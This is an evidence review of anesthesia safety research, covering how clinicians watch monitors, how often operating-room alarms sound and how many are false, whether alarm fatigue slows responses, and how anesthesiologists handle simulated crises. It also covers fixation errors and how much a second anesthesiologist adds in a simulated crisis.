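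Even in simulators, anesthesia team leaders look away from the monitor most of the time. In 23 ten-minute scenarios, *Anesthesia personnel's visual attention regarding patient monitoring* recorded them looking at it for 31% of the time, compared with the roughly 5% reported for real cases. Most of the scenarios were emergencies, and people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. The team leaders looked at the monitor about 45% more often in the emergencies than in the routine scenario, but the total time they spent looking did not increase significantly. Experience made no measurable difference, though a study of 20 team leaders could easily have missed one.

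The comparisons between busy and quiet periods are therefore more reliable than the exact times. Loeb's residents missed 16% of the values, but the share of real problems that go unnoticed for five minutes could be higher or lower.

### Too much work and too little

The evidence that a heavy workload delays noticing problems is fairly strong. It comes from two groups of residents and from anesthesiologists who were teaching, and the shorter looks at the monitor are a plausible cause. The most useful precautions are probably to have a second person help watch for problems at the beginning and end of an anesthetic, and to postpone teaching and other tasks that can wait.

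There is much less evidence that too little work does the same. Professionals fill quiet periods with other activities, and reading did not worsen their responses to the light. But these results apply to people who can move around, choose their own distractions and return to a patient they have been treating all morning. They are weak evidence about someone whose only task is to wait for a rare failure, a situation much closer to Mackworth's clock test.

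The evidence on noticing best fits the team view. Defenders of monitoring are right that a trained person usually notices a change within a minute or two, and half an hour of quiet does not make an anesthesia professional useless. But one attentive person still misses some signals for several minutes, so a patient who must be rescued quickly needs a second way for someone to find out about the problem.

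## Do alarms help or hinder?

An alarm can reach someone who isn't looking at the monitor. But operating rooms have so many alarms, most of which need no response, that people may stop reacting to them.

### Sounds and silent displays

In one experiment, 19 anesthetists canceled test alarms that a laptop set off at random during routine operations. Over 72 hours and 887 alarms, they took about 1 second to respond to a buzzer and 6 seconds to respond to a red light beside the monitor. Loeb's residents took 61 seconds on average to notice a silent change in a number. The residents had to recognize that the number was abnormal, and Loeb also tested them at busy times, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

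In a simulator trial by de Man, Erwteman and colleagues (2014), *The effect of audible alarms on anaesthesiologists' response times to adverse events*, 27 anesthesiologists noticed a fall in oxygen saturation after a median of 9 seconds and an irregular heart rhythm after 8. The same group took 34 seconds to notice a change in the shape of the electrocardiogram that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. Lema Tomé, Cabrerizo Torrente and colleagues, in *Tiempo de respuesta del anestesiólogo frente a eventos adversos*, suggest that the anesthesiologists could hear the first two problems in the monitor's continuous pulse tone, whereas the third appeared only on the screen.

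A blocked intravenous line took a median of 227 seconds to notice, and a quarter of the responses took more than six and a half minutes. Sound therefore greatly shortens T(notice), but only for problems that change something a monitor can turn into a sound.

### How often alarms sound

Kestin and colleagues studied alarms during 50 children's operations, in which the staff used five different monitors. They counted about 10 alarms per operation, or one every 4.5 minutes. They judged 75% of the alarms spurious, and only 3% showed a risk to the patient. A later study of an integrated monitor, which combines several measurements in one device, counted about 3 alarms per case.

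Later counts were higher. Schmid and colleagues (2011), in *The wolf is crying in the operating room*, recorded every alarm during 25 heart operations and filmed the anesthesia workplace. They counted 8,975 alarms, an average of 359 per operation. De Man, Greuters and Boer (2013), in *Intra-operative monitoring*, analyzed anesthesia machine records from 38 moderate-risk operations.

| | Operations | Alarms per hour | Alarms of little or no use | Urgent alarms |
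|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | 50, in children | 13 | 75% spurious | 3% showed a risk to the patient |
| de Man and colleagues | 38, moderate risk | 21 (median) | 64% clinically irrelevant | 5% needed immediate intervention |
| Schmid and colleagues | 25, heart surgery | 72 | About 80% had no therapeutic consequence | No comparable figure |

The type of surgery probably explains much of the difference in rates. During part of a heart operation, a pump takes over the patient's circulation, so readings that would normally signal an emergency are expected. Schmid's team also used the same alarm limits for every patient, whereas an anesthesia professional might have widened them. The number of devices also matters, because devices that monitor the patient separately can each sound an alarm for the same event. And a digital recording includes brief alarms that an observer might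 not write down.

The rate of urgent alarms varies less in absolute terms. In Kestin's study, 3% of alarms were urgent, or about one every two and a half hours, compared with 5% in de Man's, or about one an hour.

Intensive care units have a similar problem. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (2023) reports 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days, or one every 88 seconds at each occupied bed. Staff acted on 5% of them.

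### False alarms and nonactionable alarms

A false alarm is caused by an artifact or error when nothing is wrong with the patient or the equipment. For example, an electrical surgical tool can disturb the electrocardiogram and make the monitor report a lethal heart rhythm. A nonactionable alarm may be technically correct but needs no response. *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety* (Ruskin and Bliss, 2019) gives the example of a ventilator alarm for absent breathing that sounds while someone is placing the breathing tube.

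Researchers often use "false" for both, which makes their percentages hard to compare. A later review describes Kestin's 75% as alarms without therapeutic consequence, which could include many correct ones. The international standard for medical alarms now defines the terms more precisely. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025), an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene, within a time that depends on its priority, to prevent or counteract a decline in the patient's condition.

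Alarms caused by artifacts and alarms that are technically correct but clinically irrelevant need different remedies. Schmid's team looked more closely at 6,386 alarms classed as serious or life-threatening. Artifacts caused 30% of these. The other 4,438 were technically correct, but only 1,735 of them were clinically relevant. Eliminating every artifact would therefore have raised the relevant share from 27% to only 39%. Reducing the remaining irrelevant alarms would require information about what the surgeon and the anesthesia professional are doing.

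For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed alarms and nurses' responses to them for 210 hours at a children's hospital. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were technically correct, but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 39% were technically correct and 1% were actionable.

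### Why most alarms for rare events are wrong

Most of these are threshold alarms, which sound when a reading crosses a preset limit. Schmid's team traced 96% of their alarms to crossed limits. As OpenAnesthesia explains, the readings of healthy and endangered patients overlap, so no limit separates them perfectly. A less sensitive limit produces fewer false alarms but misses more real problems. Manufacturers generally choose sensitive limits because a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm.

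Two numbers describe how well an alarm works. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that set it off, and specificity is the share of normal periods in which it stays silent. A user hearing an alarm, however, needs to know its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that signal a real problem:

**Positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)**

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common the problem is. Suppose that one minute in 1,000 contains a real problem, and that an alarm has 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In 100,000 minutes there are 100 real problems, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds falsely in 5% of the 99,900 normal minutes, or 4,995 times. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, about 2%, are correct.

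| | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.9% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 2.0% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 9.0% |
| Specificity raised to 99.9% | 49.8% |
| Problem ten times as common | 16.7% |

Improving the sensitivity is almost useless here, because nearly all the alarms come from normal minutes. Even good alarms add up quickly. The one in this example sounds about once every 20 minutes, so six independent alarms like it would produce an alarm about every three minutes, which is close to the rate de Man's team measured. The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts from AI agents if harmful actions are rare.

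In real operations, de Man and colleagues found a positive predictive value for alarms of 20% while patients were going to sleep and 11% while they were waking up. Both values are higher than the one in the example, probably because changes that need some intervention are much more common than one minute in 1,000. But alarms sounded as often as once a minute during these two phases, which is also when Loeb's residents were worst at noticing changes on the monitor.

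An alarm that is right 2% of the time can still be useful. In the example, it raises the probability of a real problem from 0.1% to 1.9%, which easily justifies a two-second look at the patient, but not stopping the operation or giving a powerful drug. Low predictive value does most harm when each alarm requires a lot of work, or when people start skipping the check.

### Alarms as reminders

Judging alarms by how many lead to no treatment can also understate their value. Seagull and Sanderson (2001) watched how anesthetists responded to audible alarms during laparoscopic, arthroscopic, cardiac and intracranial surgery. They divided the alarms into those that required a corrective response, those that were the intended result of a decision, those that people ignored as a nuisance, and those that served as reminders.

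For example, a professional who disconnects the breathing circuit to reposition a patient expects the disconnection alarm. The professional learns nothing new from it at first, but if it continues after the move, it is a useful reminder to reconnect the circuit. A study that counted only treatments would probably class this alarm as irrelevant.

Seagull and Sanderson also found that responses to alarms varied with the phase of the operation. An alarm that someone can safely ignore while the patient is waking up might have needed immediate action an hour earlier. This is a good reason not to disable an alarm just because it is usually unhelpful. But it doesn't justify most of the alarms in the counts, because clinicians don't need a reminder every minute.

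### Whether alarm fatigue slows responses

Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly or less often after exposure to too many of them. High alarm counts do not prove that people develop it, because they might still respond promptly to 72 alarms an hour. Accident reports are also weak evidence. Ruskin and Bliss cite more than 500 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration over five years, but a death could count as alarm-related because the alarm never sounded or someone had set the wrong limit.

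Bonafide and colleagues provide some of the best evidence from real patients. They timed how long nurses took to reach or look into a room when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was inside. They then compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. (They counted false alarms as nonactionable.)

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Modeled response, intensive care | Modeled response, ward | Time by which nurses had answered 90% of ward alarms |
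|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 63.8 min |

On the ward, the median response time hardly changed with alarm exposure, from 9.8 minutes in the lowest-exposure group to 8.3 in the highest. Most of the difference between the groups came from the slowest responses, which are the most likely to exceed a rescue window.

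Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. A child who sets off 80 alarms may be sicker and need more care, which leaves the nurse less time to answer. With only 36 nurses and 40 patients, the researchers could not adjust for workload. Some of the delay may also have been reasonable, since a nurse who has repeatedly found a restless child with a loose sensor has reason to expect the same again.

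*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found only one other study that compared alarm exposure with response time. Nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. The researchers found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms specifically. The review excluded operating rooms because an anesthesia professional is usually already with the patient. That person can check an alarm by turning around, while a ward nurse may have to leave another patient.

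The simulator trial by de Man, Erwteman and colleagues is a more direct test for anesthesia. Each anesthesiologist took part in two 20-minute sessions, one with a frequent low carbon dioxide alarm unrelated to the emergencies. The alarm did not measurably change how fast they noticed the emergencies or how hard they felt they were working.

Lema Tomé and colleagues point out that a simulator is quieter than an operating room and that its participants expect something to go wrong. The trial also tested distraction more than fatigue. The participants all had at least three years' experience, and one session without alarms could not undo the habits they had formed. The trial did not test whether they would have responded if the low carbon dioxide alarm had become important.

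In real operations, anesthesia professionals seem to react quickly. Schmid's team measured an average reaction time of 4 seconds, despite more than one alarm a minute. When other researchers triggered a false oximeter alarm during 270 operations, the anesthesiologists' median response time was 9 seconds. These figures are evidence against widespread neglect of alarms. But a quick reaction may only mean that someone pressed the silence button. A 2013 review also cites two studies in which anesthesiologists responded more slowly when alarms were less reliable.

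*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers don't agree on how to measure alarm fatigue and haven't established how strongly it is related to alarm load. The evidence for delayed responses is moderately good for nurses who have to come from elsewhere, but for anesthesia professionals beside the patient, the claim still rests largely on alarm counts.

### Ways to reduce the number of alarms

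Many readings cross a limit only slightly and return to normal within seconds, so a short delay before the alarm sounds can prevent many alarms. Ruskin and Bliss describe a system that delayed the alarm only when a reading was less than 4% beyond its limit, which reduced false alarms by 74%. In intensive care recordings, a fixed delay of 14 seconds would have removed half the false alarms, and 19 seconds two-thirds.

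The delay leaves less time for rescue. With a working alarm, the disconnected breathing circuit left 142 seconds to spare, so another 14 seconds of delay would still leave 128. Delay is more worrying when oxygen falls suddenly and severely, so a delay that shrinks as the reading gets worse seems better than a fixed one.

Changing the limits can have a similar effect. Paine and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which lowering the oxygen saturation limit from 90% to 85% reduced alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more true episodes of low oxygen. In a patient who has stopped breathing and used up the stored oxygen, saturation falls five points in about ten seconds, so the lower limit delays the alarm only briefly. However, a patient whose saturation settles at 87% would never set off the alarm.

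Setting alarm limits for each patient avoids some of this trade-off. In *Medical Alarms*, Burdick, Taber and colleagues (2023) report that software for customizing limits reduced alarms in an intensive care unit by up to 16%. The reduction is modest, but customizing limits probably carries less risk than using a lower limit for everyone.

A monitor can also compare several signals before it sounds an alarm. If the electrocardiogram shows a lethal rhythm while the oximeter and blood pressure show a normal pulse, the electrocardiogram is probably wrong. In the earlier example, requiring two such alarms to agree would raise the positive predictive value from 2% to 28% and lower the sensitivity only from 99% to 98%, if their errors were independent. In practice the errors often aren't independent, because a patient's movement can disturb several sensors at once.

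Ruskin and Bliss cite a machine learning program that combined three signals and suppressed 77% of false alarms. An earlier program reduced the share of heart rhythm alarms that were false from 42.7% to 17.2%, but it also suppressed 9.7% of the true alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment. Exempting such dangerous rhythms was a much better tradeoff, even though the false share then fell only to 22.7%.

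Several of these methods were tested only on stored recordings. Such tests can show how many alarms would disappear, but not whether people would respond faster to the ones that remain.

### New alarm sounds

Older alarm sounds did little to help people diagnose problems. In one experiment, anesthetists identified which device was sounding only 33% of the time, and how urgent they thought a sound was had no relation to how urgent the problem was.

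Designers have since developed auditory icons, sounds that resemble what they monitor, such as a "lub-dub" for the heart. According to Burdick and colleagues, people learn these more easily and are better at telling simultaneous alarms apart in simulations. The international standard has included them since 2020. This is promising because auditory icons could shorten T(diagnose) as well as T(notice).

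Philips made a more modest change, softening its existing alarm sounds and trying to make the priority levels easier to distinguish. Gasciauskaite, Senn and colleagues (2026), in *Anesthesia Providers' Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System*, surveyed 90 anesthesia professionals in Zurich before the change and 77 of them afterward. When asked how they felt about the sounds, they expressed positive emotions in 26.6% of their comments before the change and 51.7% after.

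Complaints that the alarms worked poorly also rose, from 11.5% to 22.5% of comments. One person wrote that the new sounds often went unnoticed in hectic situations. Requests for clearer differences between alarms rose from 9.8% to 32.1% of suggested changes. The rules for when an alarm sounds had not changed, so staff still heard the same excess of alarms, though the sounds were more pleasant.

The survey didn't measure response times, so it can't show whether the softer sounds made anyone slower. It does show that comfort is a poor measure of an alarm's safety. Few staff seemed eager to work without alarms. When asked to imagine a silent operating room, they expressed uncertainty or stress more often than relief.

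### Whether earlier warnings improve treatment

If alarms work mainly by giving people more time, a more sensitive alarm should lead to earlier treatment. A German university hospital tested this almost by accident in 2016, when it raised the limit for its low blood pressure alarm without telling the anesthesiologists. Researchers compared 4,222 patients from the three months before and after the change. The share of readings in the low range barely changed (6.05% before and 5.99% after), although the odds that a patient had any low reading fell by 16%.

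The later patients were somewhat healthier, so even the small improvement is uncertain. The researchers also had no record of how often the alarm sounded or whether staff had reset it. Still, the result suggests that a slightly earlier warning helps little when staff already know that the blood pressure is falling, or don't think it needs treatment yet.

Trials of more elaborate warnings have had mixed results. In one, clinicians responded to 51% of alerts about a dangerous combination of low blood pressure and deep anesthesia, and the alerts did not reduce deaths. In another, clinicians ignored half the warnings from software that predicted episodes of low blood pressure, even though it came with a treatment plan, and patients had no fewer episodes.

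In a trial of 60 patients, an early warning system did reduce low blood pressure. The researchers had asked the anesthesiologists to respond to the warnings and kept an observer in the room, yet the anesthesiologists still did not respond to 36% of the warnings. The trial was small, and its system may have been better. But the result is easier to explain if warnings help only when anesthesiologists are expected to respond, as the team view predicts, than if an earlier signal is enough by itself.

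## Do experts do the right thing once a crisis has begun?

An anesthesia professional who notices that a patient's blood pressure has collapsed still has to work out why. The cause might be bleeding, an allergic reaction or a failing heart, and each needs a different treatment. Researchers can rarely study this part of a rescue in real operations because serious crises are uncommon and unpredictable. Records made afterward are unreliable because people in a crisis miss information and lose their sense of time, as Schwid and O'Donnell (1992) point out in *APSF Sponsored Simulator Research Aims at Reducing Errors*. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulators, where researchers can stage the same crisis for many people.

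### How a simulated crisis works

*Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia* (Neville, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical simulation. The patient is a mannequin with a pulse, heart and lung sounds, and a chest that rises and falls. It lies in a room with a real anesthesia machine, monitor and defibrillator, and actors play the surgeon and nurses. The vital signs start normal and worsen according to a script, then recover or deteriorate depending on what the participants do. The case ends after about 20 minutes. An instructor discusses it with the participants, and observers score the video.

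The actors and instructors supply what the mannequin can't. *Evaluation of Anesthesia Residents Using Mannequin-based Simulation* (Schwid, Rooke and colleagues, 2002) staged an allergic reaction, but the mannequin could not develop a rash, so participants learned of one only if they asked.

Researchers score performance mainly with a checklist, on which an observer marks which steps the participant carried out, sometimes within a time limit, or with an overall rating by an experienced anesthesiologist. Observers usually agree better on checklists, but a simple count gives a minor step the same weight as a vital one. Neville's team addressed this by setting the technical score to zero if participants missed either of two essential steps. One was giving dantrolene, the drug that treats malignant hyperthermia, within ten minutes of its arrival.

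### How quickly residents responded

Gaba and DeAnda (1989), in *The response of anesthesia trainees to simulated critical incidents*, timed ten first-year and nine second-year residents as they dealt with five problems.

| Problem | Mean time to detect (standard deviation) | Mean time to begin correction (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 7 s (5) | Quick, but with major errors in 58% of cases |
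| Disconnected breathing circuit | 21 s (17) | Quick |
| Breathing tube pushed too far, so that it supplies only one lung | 105 s (142) | 555 s (358) |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) with low blood pressure | 111 s (158) | 365 s (121) |
| Kinked intravenous line | 238 s (269) | Quick once detected |

The residents handled the disconnected circuit well. They noticed it in about 25 seconds, the time assumed in the earlier example with a working alarm, which would leave plenty of time to reconnect it. They took longest to notice the kinked line, and inexperience is probably not the main reason. De Man's more experienced anesthesiologists took almost as long to notice a blocked line 25 years later.

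With the misplaced tube and the irregular rhythm, most of the delay came after detection. Even if Gaba and DeAnda measured both detection and correction times from the start of the problem, the residents took an average of more than seven minutes after detecting a problem to begin correcting the tube, and more than four to begin correcting the rhythm. In the cardiac arrest, they were quick to detect the problem and begin correcting it, but most of them then made a major error, so reaction time is a poor guide to whether a rescue will succeed.

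The residents also varied greatly in how long they took to detect problems. For three of the problems, the standard deviation of the detection time was larger than the mean, which usually happens when a few people are extremely slow.

### What experience adds

Second-year residents corrected problems faster than first-years overall, but did not detect them faster. Two years later, DeAnda and Gaba gave the same problems to eight experienced anesthesiologists (*Role of experience in the response to simulated critical incidents*, 1991). They tended to react faster than the residents, but the difference from the second-years was not statistically significant, and they still made unplanned errors. With only eight experienced anesthesiologists, the study could easily have missed a real advantage.

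Murray, Boulet and colleagues (2007) got a similar result in a larger comparison, *Performance of residents and anesthesiologists in a simulation-based skill assessment*. The 35 experienced anesthesiologists scored about the same as residents who were past the beginner stage, and scores varied widely within every group.

So crisis skills seem to improve quickly in the first year or two and then level off, probably because ordinary work provides little practice at rare emergencies. DeAnda and Gaba thought that formal reasoning played only a minor part in how people responded, which suggests that people relied mostly on practiced routines. But some emergencies are too rare for anyone to develop a routine at work. Neville and colleagues estimated that malignant hyperthermia occurs in one in 50,000 to 100,000 adult anesthetics. An anesthesiologist who gave 500 adult anesthetics a year for 30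 years would have at most about a one-in-four chance of seeing a case.

Teaching can make up for some of this. Neville's 30 residents attended a two-hour class on malignant hyperthermia a week before their simulation. Working in pairs, they did well even without a poster or phone app to guide them, averaging 74 out of 95 technical points (83 with either aid). Every pair completed the essential steps. But they had good reason to expect malignant hyperthermia, so the result is better evidence of how well they could treat it than of how soon they would have suspected it in an ordinary operation.

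### Fixation errors

A fixation error is sticking to a first diagnosis or plan despite evidence against it. APSF's *On Reducing Fixation Errors* (2019) describes three forms. In "this and only this," the person considers a single explanation. In "everything but this," they consider many explanations but never the right one. In "everything is okay," they don't accept there is a problem.

While reviewing the recordings of the 19 residents, DeAnda and Gaba noticed problems that nobody had scripted. *Unplanned incidents during comprehensive anesthesia simulation* (1990) reports 132 of them, or about seven per resident. Human errors such as slips accounted for 66%, fixation errors for 20.5% and equipment failures for 3%. The cause of the rest was unknown. The residents averaged more than one fixation error each in a single session. Most of the incidents were minor, but DeAnda and Gaba classed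 27% as critical.

Experienced anesthesiologists make fixation errors too. Schwid and O'Donnell tested ten residents, ten faculty anesthesiologists and ten anesthesiologists in private practice on a personal-computer simulator. Their paper, *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992), classed 63% of the 30 as having made a fixation error.

Schwid's later mannequin study gives an example of such an error. The 99 residents had 15 minutes to diagnose and treat a severe allergic reaction, and 34% never identified it. The most common wrong diagnosis was that the patient had lost too much fluid or blood. Some residents insisted on this even though the surgeon told them there was no heavy bleeding. Another 15% thought the blood pressure monitor was broken.

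Suspecting the monitor can be reasonable, since monitors sometimes fail. But the residents could have felt for a pulse, which takes a few seconds and would have shown that the low reading was real. Schwid and colleagues acknowledge that people may distrust equipment more in a simulator than in an operating room.

A misleading start does not always produce a fixation error. *The impact of the framing effect on performance* (2025), a randomized trial, tested whether the wording of a handover could mislead doctors in a simulated emergency. The wording did not affect how long they took to reach the correct diagnosis.

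Reports of real incidents also suggest that misunderstanding is a common problem. In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) had two experts review reports from a German database. The experts attributed 38% of the incidents mainly to a failure to perceive information and 31.5% to a failure to understand it. They judged from short written accounts after the event, so the exact shares are uncertain.

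### Treating before the diagnosis is certain

Of Schwid and O'Donnell's 30 anesthesiologists, 28 recognized that the breathing tube had gone into the esophagus, usually because the monitor showed no exhaled carbon dioxide. The other two were residents, one of whom diagnosed a severe airway spasm while the other blamed the monitor. All 99 residents in the 2002 study corrected the same mistake within five minutes, although an actor playing a trainee paramedic had placed the tube, which may have made them suspicious.

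They did much worse on problems with less distinctive signs or more complicated treatments:

- 40% correctly diagnosed a severe allergic reaction.
- 27% adequately treated a heart that was short of blood.
- 30% managed a cardiac arrest according to the guidelines. Among those who had taken a resuscitation course in the previous six months, the figure was 71%.

Nine of the 30 undertreated a severe fall in blood pressure while they looked for its cause. This mistake was sometimes more dangerous than failing to make the diagnosis. Fluids and drugs can support the pressure before anyone knows why it fell, and doing this first gives the professional more time to find the cause.

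Many participants saw a fast heart rate, assumed the patient was too lightly anesthetized, and gave more anesthetic without checking the blood pressure. Extra anesthetic can make low blood pressure worse. Participants who measured the pressure only every three minutes made more treatment errors than those who measured it more often.

The same mistake occurred with mannequins, so the inability to feel a pulse through a computer screen doesn't fully explain it. In the 2002 study, 10% of the residents gave a drug to slow the heart while the blood pressure was dangerously low, often relying on a reading three to five minutes old. Schwid and colleagues note that a resident had recently done the same thing to a real patient, in a case that led to charges of negligent homicide. The problem went well beyond misreading one sign, as 29% of the residents never gave epinephrine, the main treatment for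 a severe allergic reaction, and 40% did not turn down the anesthetic.

### Whether more monitoring speeds up diagnosis

If people misdiagnose because they lack information, more monitoring equipment should help. Lampotang, Gravenstein and colleagues (1998) tested this in *Influence of pulse oximetry and capnography on time to diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 113 anesthesiologists to treat a simulated patient with or without readings of oxygen saturation and exhaled carbon dioxide. Each anesthesiologist faced one of four problems: malignant hyperthermia, a collapsed lung, a blood clot in the lungs, or an oxygen supply that contained no oxygen.

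The readings significantly shortened the time to a correct diagnosis only for the faulty oxygen supply, from a median of more than 480 seconds to 432. With four comparisons, there was about a 7% chance of at least one result this strong even if the readings made no difference. The result is still believable, because an oximeter is good at revealing a lack of oxygen. The researchers analyzed only 91 participants, or about 11 for each combination of problem and monitoring, so they could have missed a useful benefit for the other three problems.

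The 432 seconds are more worrying than the small difference between the groups, because a patient ventilated with gas that contains no oxygen would probably come to harm in less than seven minutes. The anesthesiologist could prevent this by switching to a separate oxygen cylinder, even before anyone had found the fault in the supply. The result is consistent with the Danish oximetry trial, which suggested that in real patients, monitors help clinicians detect a problem much more than they help them find its cause.

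### When people recognize a crisis but delay acting

*Clinical triggers and vital signs influencing crisis acknowledgment and calls for help* (Matern, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) studied when fully qualified anesthesiologists decide that a situation has become a crisis. Nineteen managed a simulated allergic reaction and called for help when they thought a crisis had begun. Another 41 watched and recorded when they thought it had begun. The patient deteriorated the same way each time, but the earliest and latest responses were 421 seconds apart. Nearly half the participants acknowledged the crisis only after the patient's average blood pressure had fallen below 65 mmHg, a standard threshold for dangerously low pressure.

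The observers were no faster or slower than the people in charge. This is some evidence that a person who only watches can recognize a crisis as well as the person doing the work. But the observers had nothing else to do and knew that a crisis was coming, so their task was much easier than supervising a machine that rarely fails.

In *From communication to action*, Popov and Rochlen (2025) analyzed recordings of 22 US board-certified anesthesiologists. Each had to manage a case of malignant hyperthermia during a simulated gallbladder operation, with other people playing the surgeon and an assistant. The researchers classed only five of the 22 teams as high-performing, based mainly on how soon they gave dantrolene.

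| | Five high-performing teams | Other 17 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to call for help | 5 min 42 s | 5 min 57 s |
| Asked the surgeon to pause | 5 of 5 | 8 of 17 |
| Mean time to first dantrolene | 9 min 35 s | 12 min 41 s |

Both groups called for help at about the same time, so the slower teams' three-minute delay in treatment arose mostly after the call. They kept asking for information and assessing the situation, while the faster teams more often went on to state a plan and carry it out.

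This pattern is the reverse of fixation: the team keeps its options open for too long. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* presents a theory based on how 39 residents treated a simulated breathing problem. In this theory, solving the problem includes acting as well as interpreting the signs and developing possible diagnoses. For example, switching from the ventilator to a hand-squeezed bag also helps with diagnosis.

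Popov and Rochlen's evidence is suggestive but somewhat circular, because they used good communication as one criterion for choosing the high-performing teams and then compared how the two groups communicated. One of them also judged the performances and helped classify the conversations. The treatment times are more reliable, but the comparison includes only five high-performing teams.

### The largest test of practicing anesthesiologists

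Weinger and colleagues (2017) ran the most thorough study, *Simulation-based assessment of the management of critical events by board-certified anesthesiologists*. They recorded 263 board-certified anesthesiologists in 284 simulated crises at eight centers. The participants were already attending simulation courses to maintain their certification, and nobody told them in advance what the crisis would be.

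The four crises were hidden bleeding during abdominal surgery, malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to a local anesthetic, and atrial fibrillation followed by a heart attack. Ten independent experts agreed on 16 to 20 critical steps for each. Trained anesthesiologists who did not know which center they were watching then scored the videos.

Participants completed a median of 81% of the critical steps, with a range from 42% to 100%. They missed at least four steps in 46% of the crises. Raters judged that the participant had performed at the level of a board-certified anesthesiologist in 70% of the crises.

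Participants generally responded well at first but were worse at following up. In the bleeding case, all gave a drug to raise the blood pressure, and 87% asked for blood. But only 42% started a transfusion, and 27% never asked the surgeon to open the abdomen, which was the way to stop the bleeding. In malignant hyperthermia, 92% sent for dantrolene and 77% gave at least one vial. Some participants may have run out of time, because each case lasted about 20 minutes.

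Weinger and colleagues call this a failure to escalate, meaning participants did not move to a stronger treatment when the first one failed. For example, they kept using mild drugs for low blood pressure when the patient needed epinephrine. They also hesitated to speak up when the surgeon needed to change course, did not always use the help available, and sometimes departed from established guidelines.

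The 81% probably overstates how well participants did unaided. A step counted even if a helper performed it, and the actors prompted participants who missed certain essential steps. If nobody had given the patient with atrial fibrillation an electric shock after 12 minutes, the actor playing the surgeon asked why not, but 18% still never gave the shock.

Younger anesthesiologists received higher ratings, but no other personal characteristic predicted performance. Participants who had been in a simulator before did no better than those who hadn't. This doesn't show that simulation training fails, because Weinger's team asked only whether participants had any earlier experience. Someone who had taken one course on a different topic ten years earlier counted the same as someone who had practiced these emergencies the month before.

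### What a second anesthesiologist adds

In each crisis, a second board-certified anesthesiologist waited in another room without knowing what was happening. The second came in when the first called for help, but not before 9 minutes had passed, and came in at 12 minutes if the first had not called. The raters judged the first anesthesiologist and then the pair.

| Crisis | First anesthesiologist satisfactory | Pair satisfactory |
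|---|---|---|
| Hidden bleeding | 85% | 88% |
| Malignant hyperthermia | 77% | 82% |
| Atrial fibrillation, then heart attack | 64% | 71% |
| Reaction to a local anesthetic | 57% | 79% |
| All four | 70% | 80% |

About a third of the unsatisfactory performances became satisfactory once the second person arrived, and only one became worse. The gain was largest in the crisis that people handled worst alone. The second person has not committed to a diagnosis, so they may be less likely to repeat a fixation error. They can also remember a treatment the first person forgot, or do one task while the first person does another. The study can't separate these explanations.

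The study also can't show exactly how much the helper contributed. Weinger and colleagues did not randomly assign some anesthesiologists to continue alone, and some might have recovered without help given a few more minutes. The raters knew when they were judging a pair, which could have affected their scores. Still, a one-in-three recovery rate with almost no harm is fairly good evidence for the team view, at least in crises that last long enough.

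The timing is an important limit, because nine minutes would be far too late for a disconnected breathing circuit. Many participants from private practice also said they rarely have another board-certified anesthesiologist available to help.

### How much weight the results can bear

*Simulation-Based Evaluation Among Board-Certified Anesthesiologists Managing Adverse Events* (Greenberg and Weinger, 2017) repeats two cautions from an editorial about the study. Participants were working in an unfamiliar room, and they may not have seen or reviewed these emergencies recently. The unfamiliar room probably made them look worse than they are. The possible lack of recent review is less of an objection, since people facing a rare emergency in real life usually haven't reviewed it recently either.

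Other factors probably made the participants look better. They were volunteers who were younger and more likely to work in academic hospitals than anesthesiologists in general, and they knew that something would go wrong.

The 70% also depends on the raters. When two of them scored the same performance, they disagreed in 28% of cases about whether it was satisfactory, and Weinger's team used the more favorable score. Among performances with two raters, this rule would have raised the satisfactory share by about 14 percentage points compared with an average rater. But only about one crisis in six had more than one rater, so the rule added roughly two points to the overall figure. The disagreement is a bigger concern than the scoring rule, because different raters could have produced a noticeably different result. The raters agreed much better on which steps participants had completed.

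We also can't conclude that 30% of anesthesiologists are bad at crises, because performance in one crisis may not predict performance in another. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) compared 18 participants who had each led two different crises, and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between their two performances. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.6. The paper estimates that scoring one person reliably would take more than 20 scenarios.

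Someone who treats bleeding expertly may struggle with a drug reaction. If so, a hospital can't solve the problem by relying on its best rescuers, and most professionals probably need support in some kinds of crisis.

### Why harm is still rare

Anesthesia seems to injure far fewer patients than one would expect from simulations, in which nearly a third of crises go badly. Weinger and colleagues point out that serious crises are uncommon and suggest several other explanations. When rescue fails, doctors may blame the patient's illness or not report it. Less capable anesthesiologists may choose simpler cases, or whoever makes the schedule may give them simpler cases. Few of them work entirely alone. In a real emergency, a large hospital can often send several people to help, whereas the simulation provided one.

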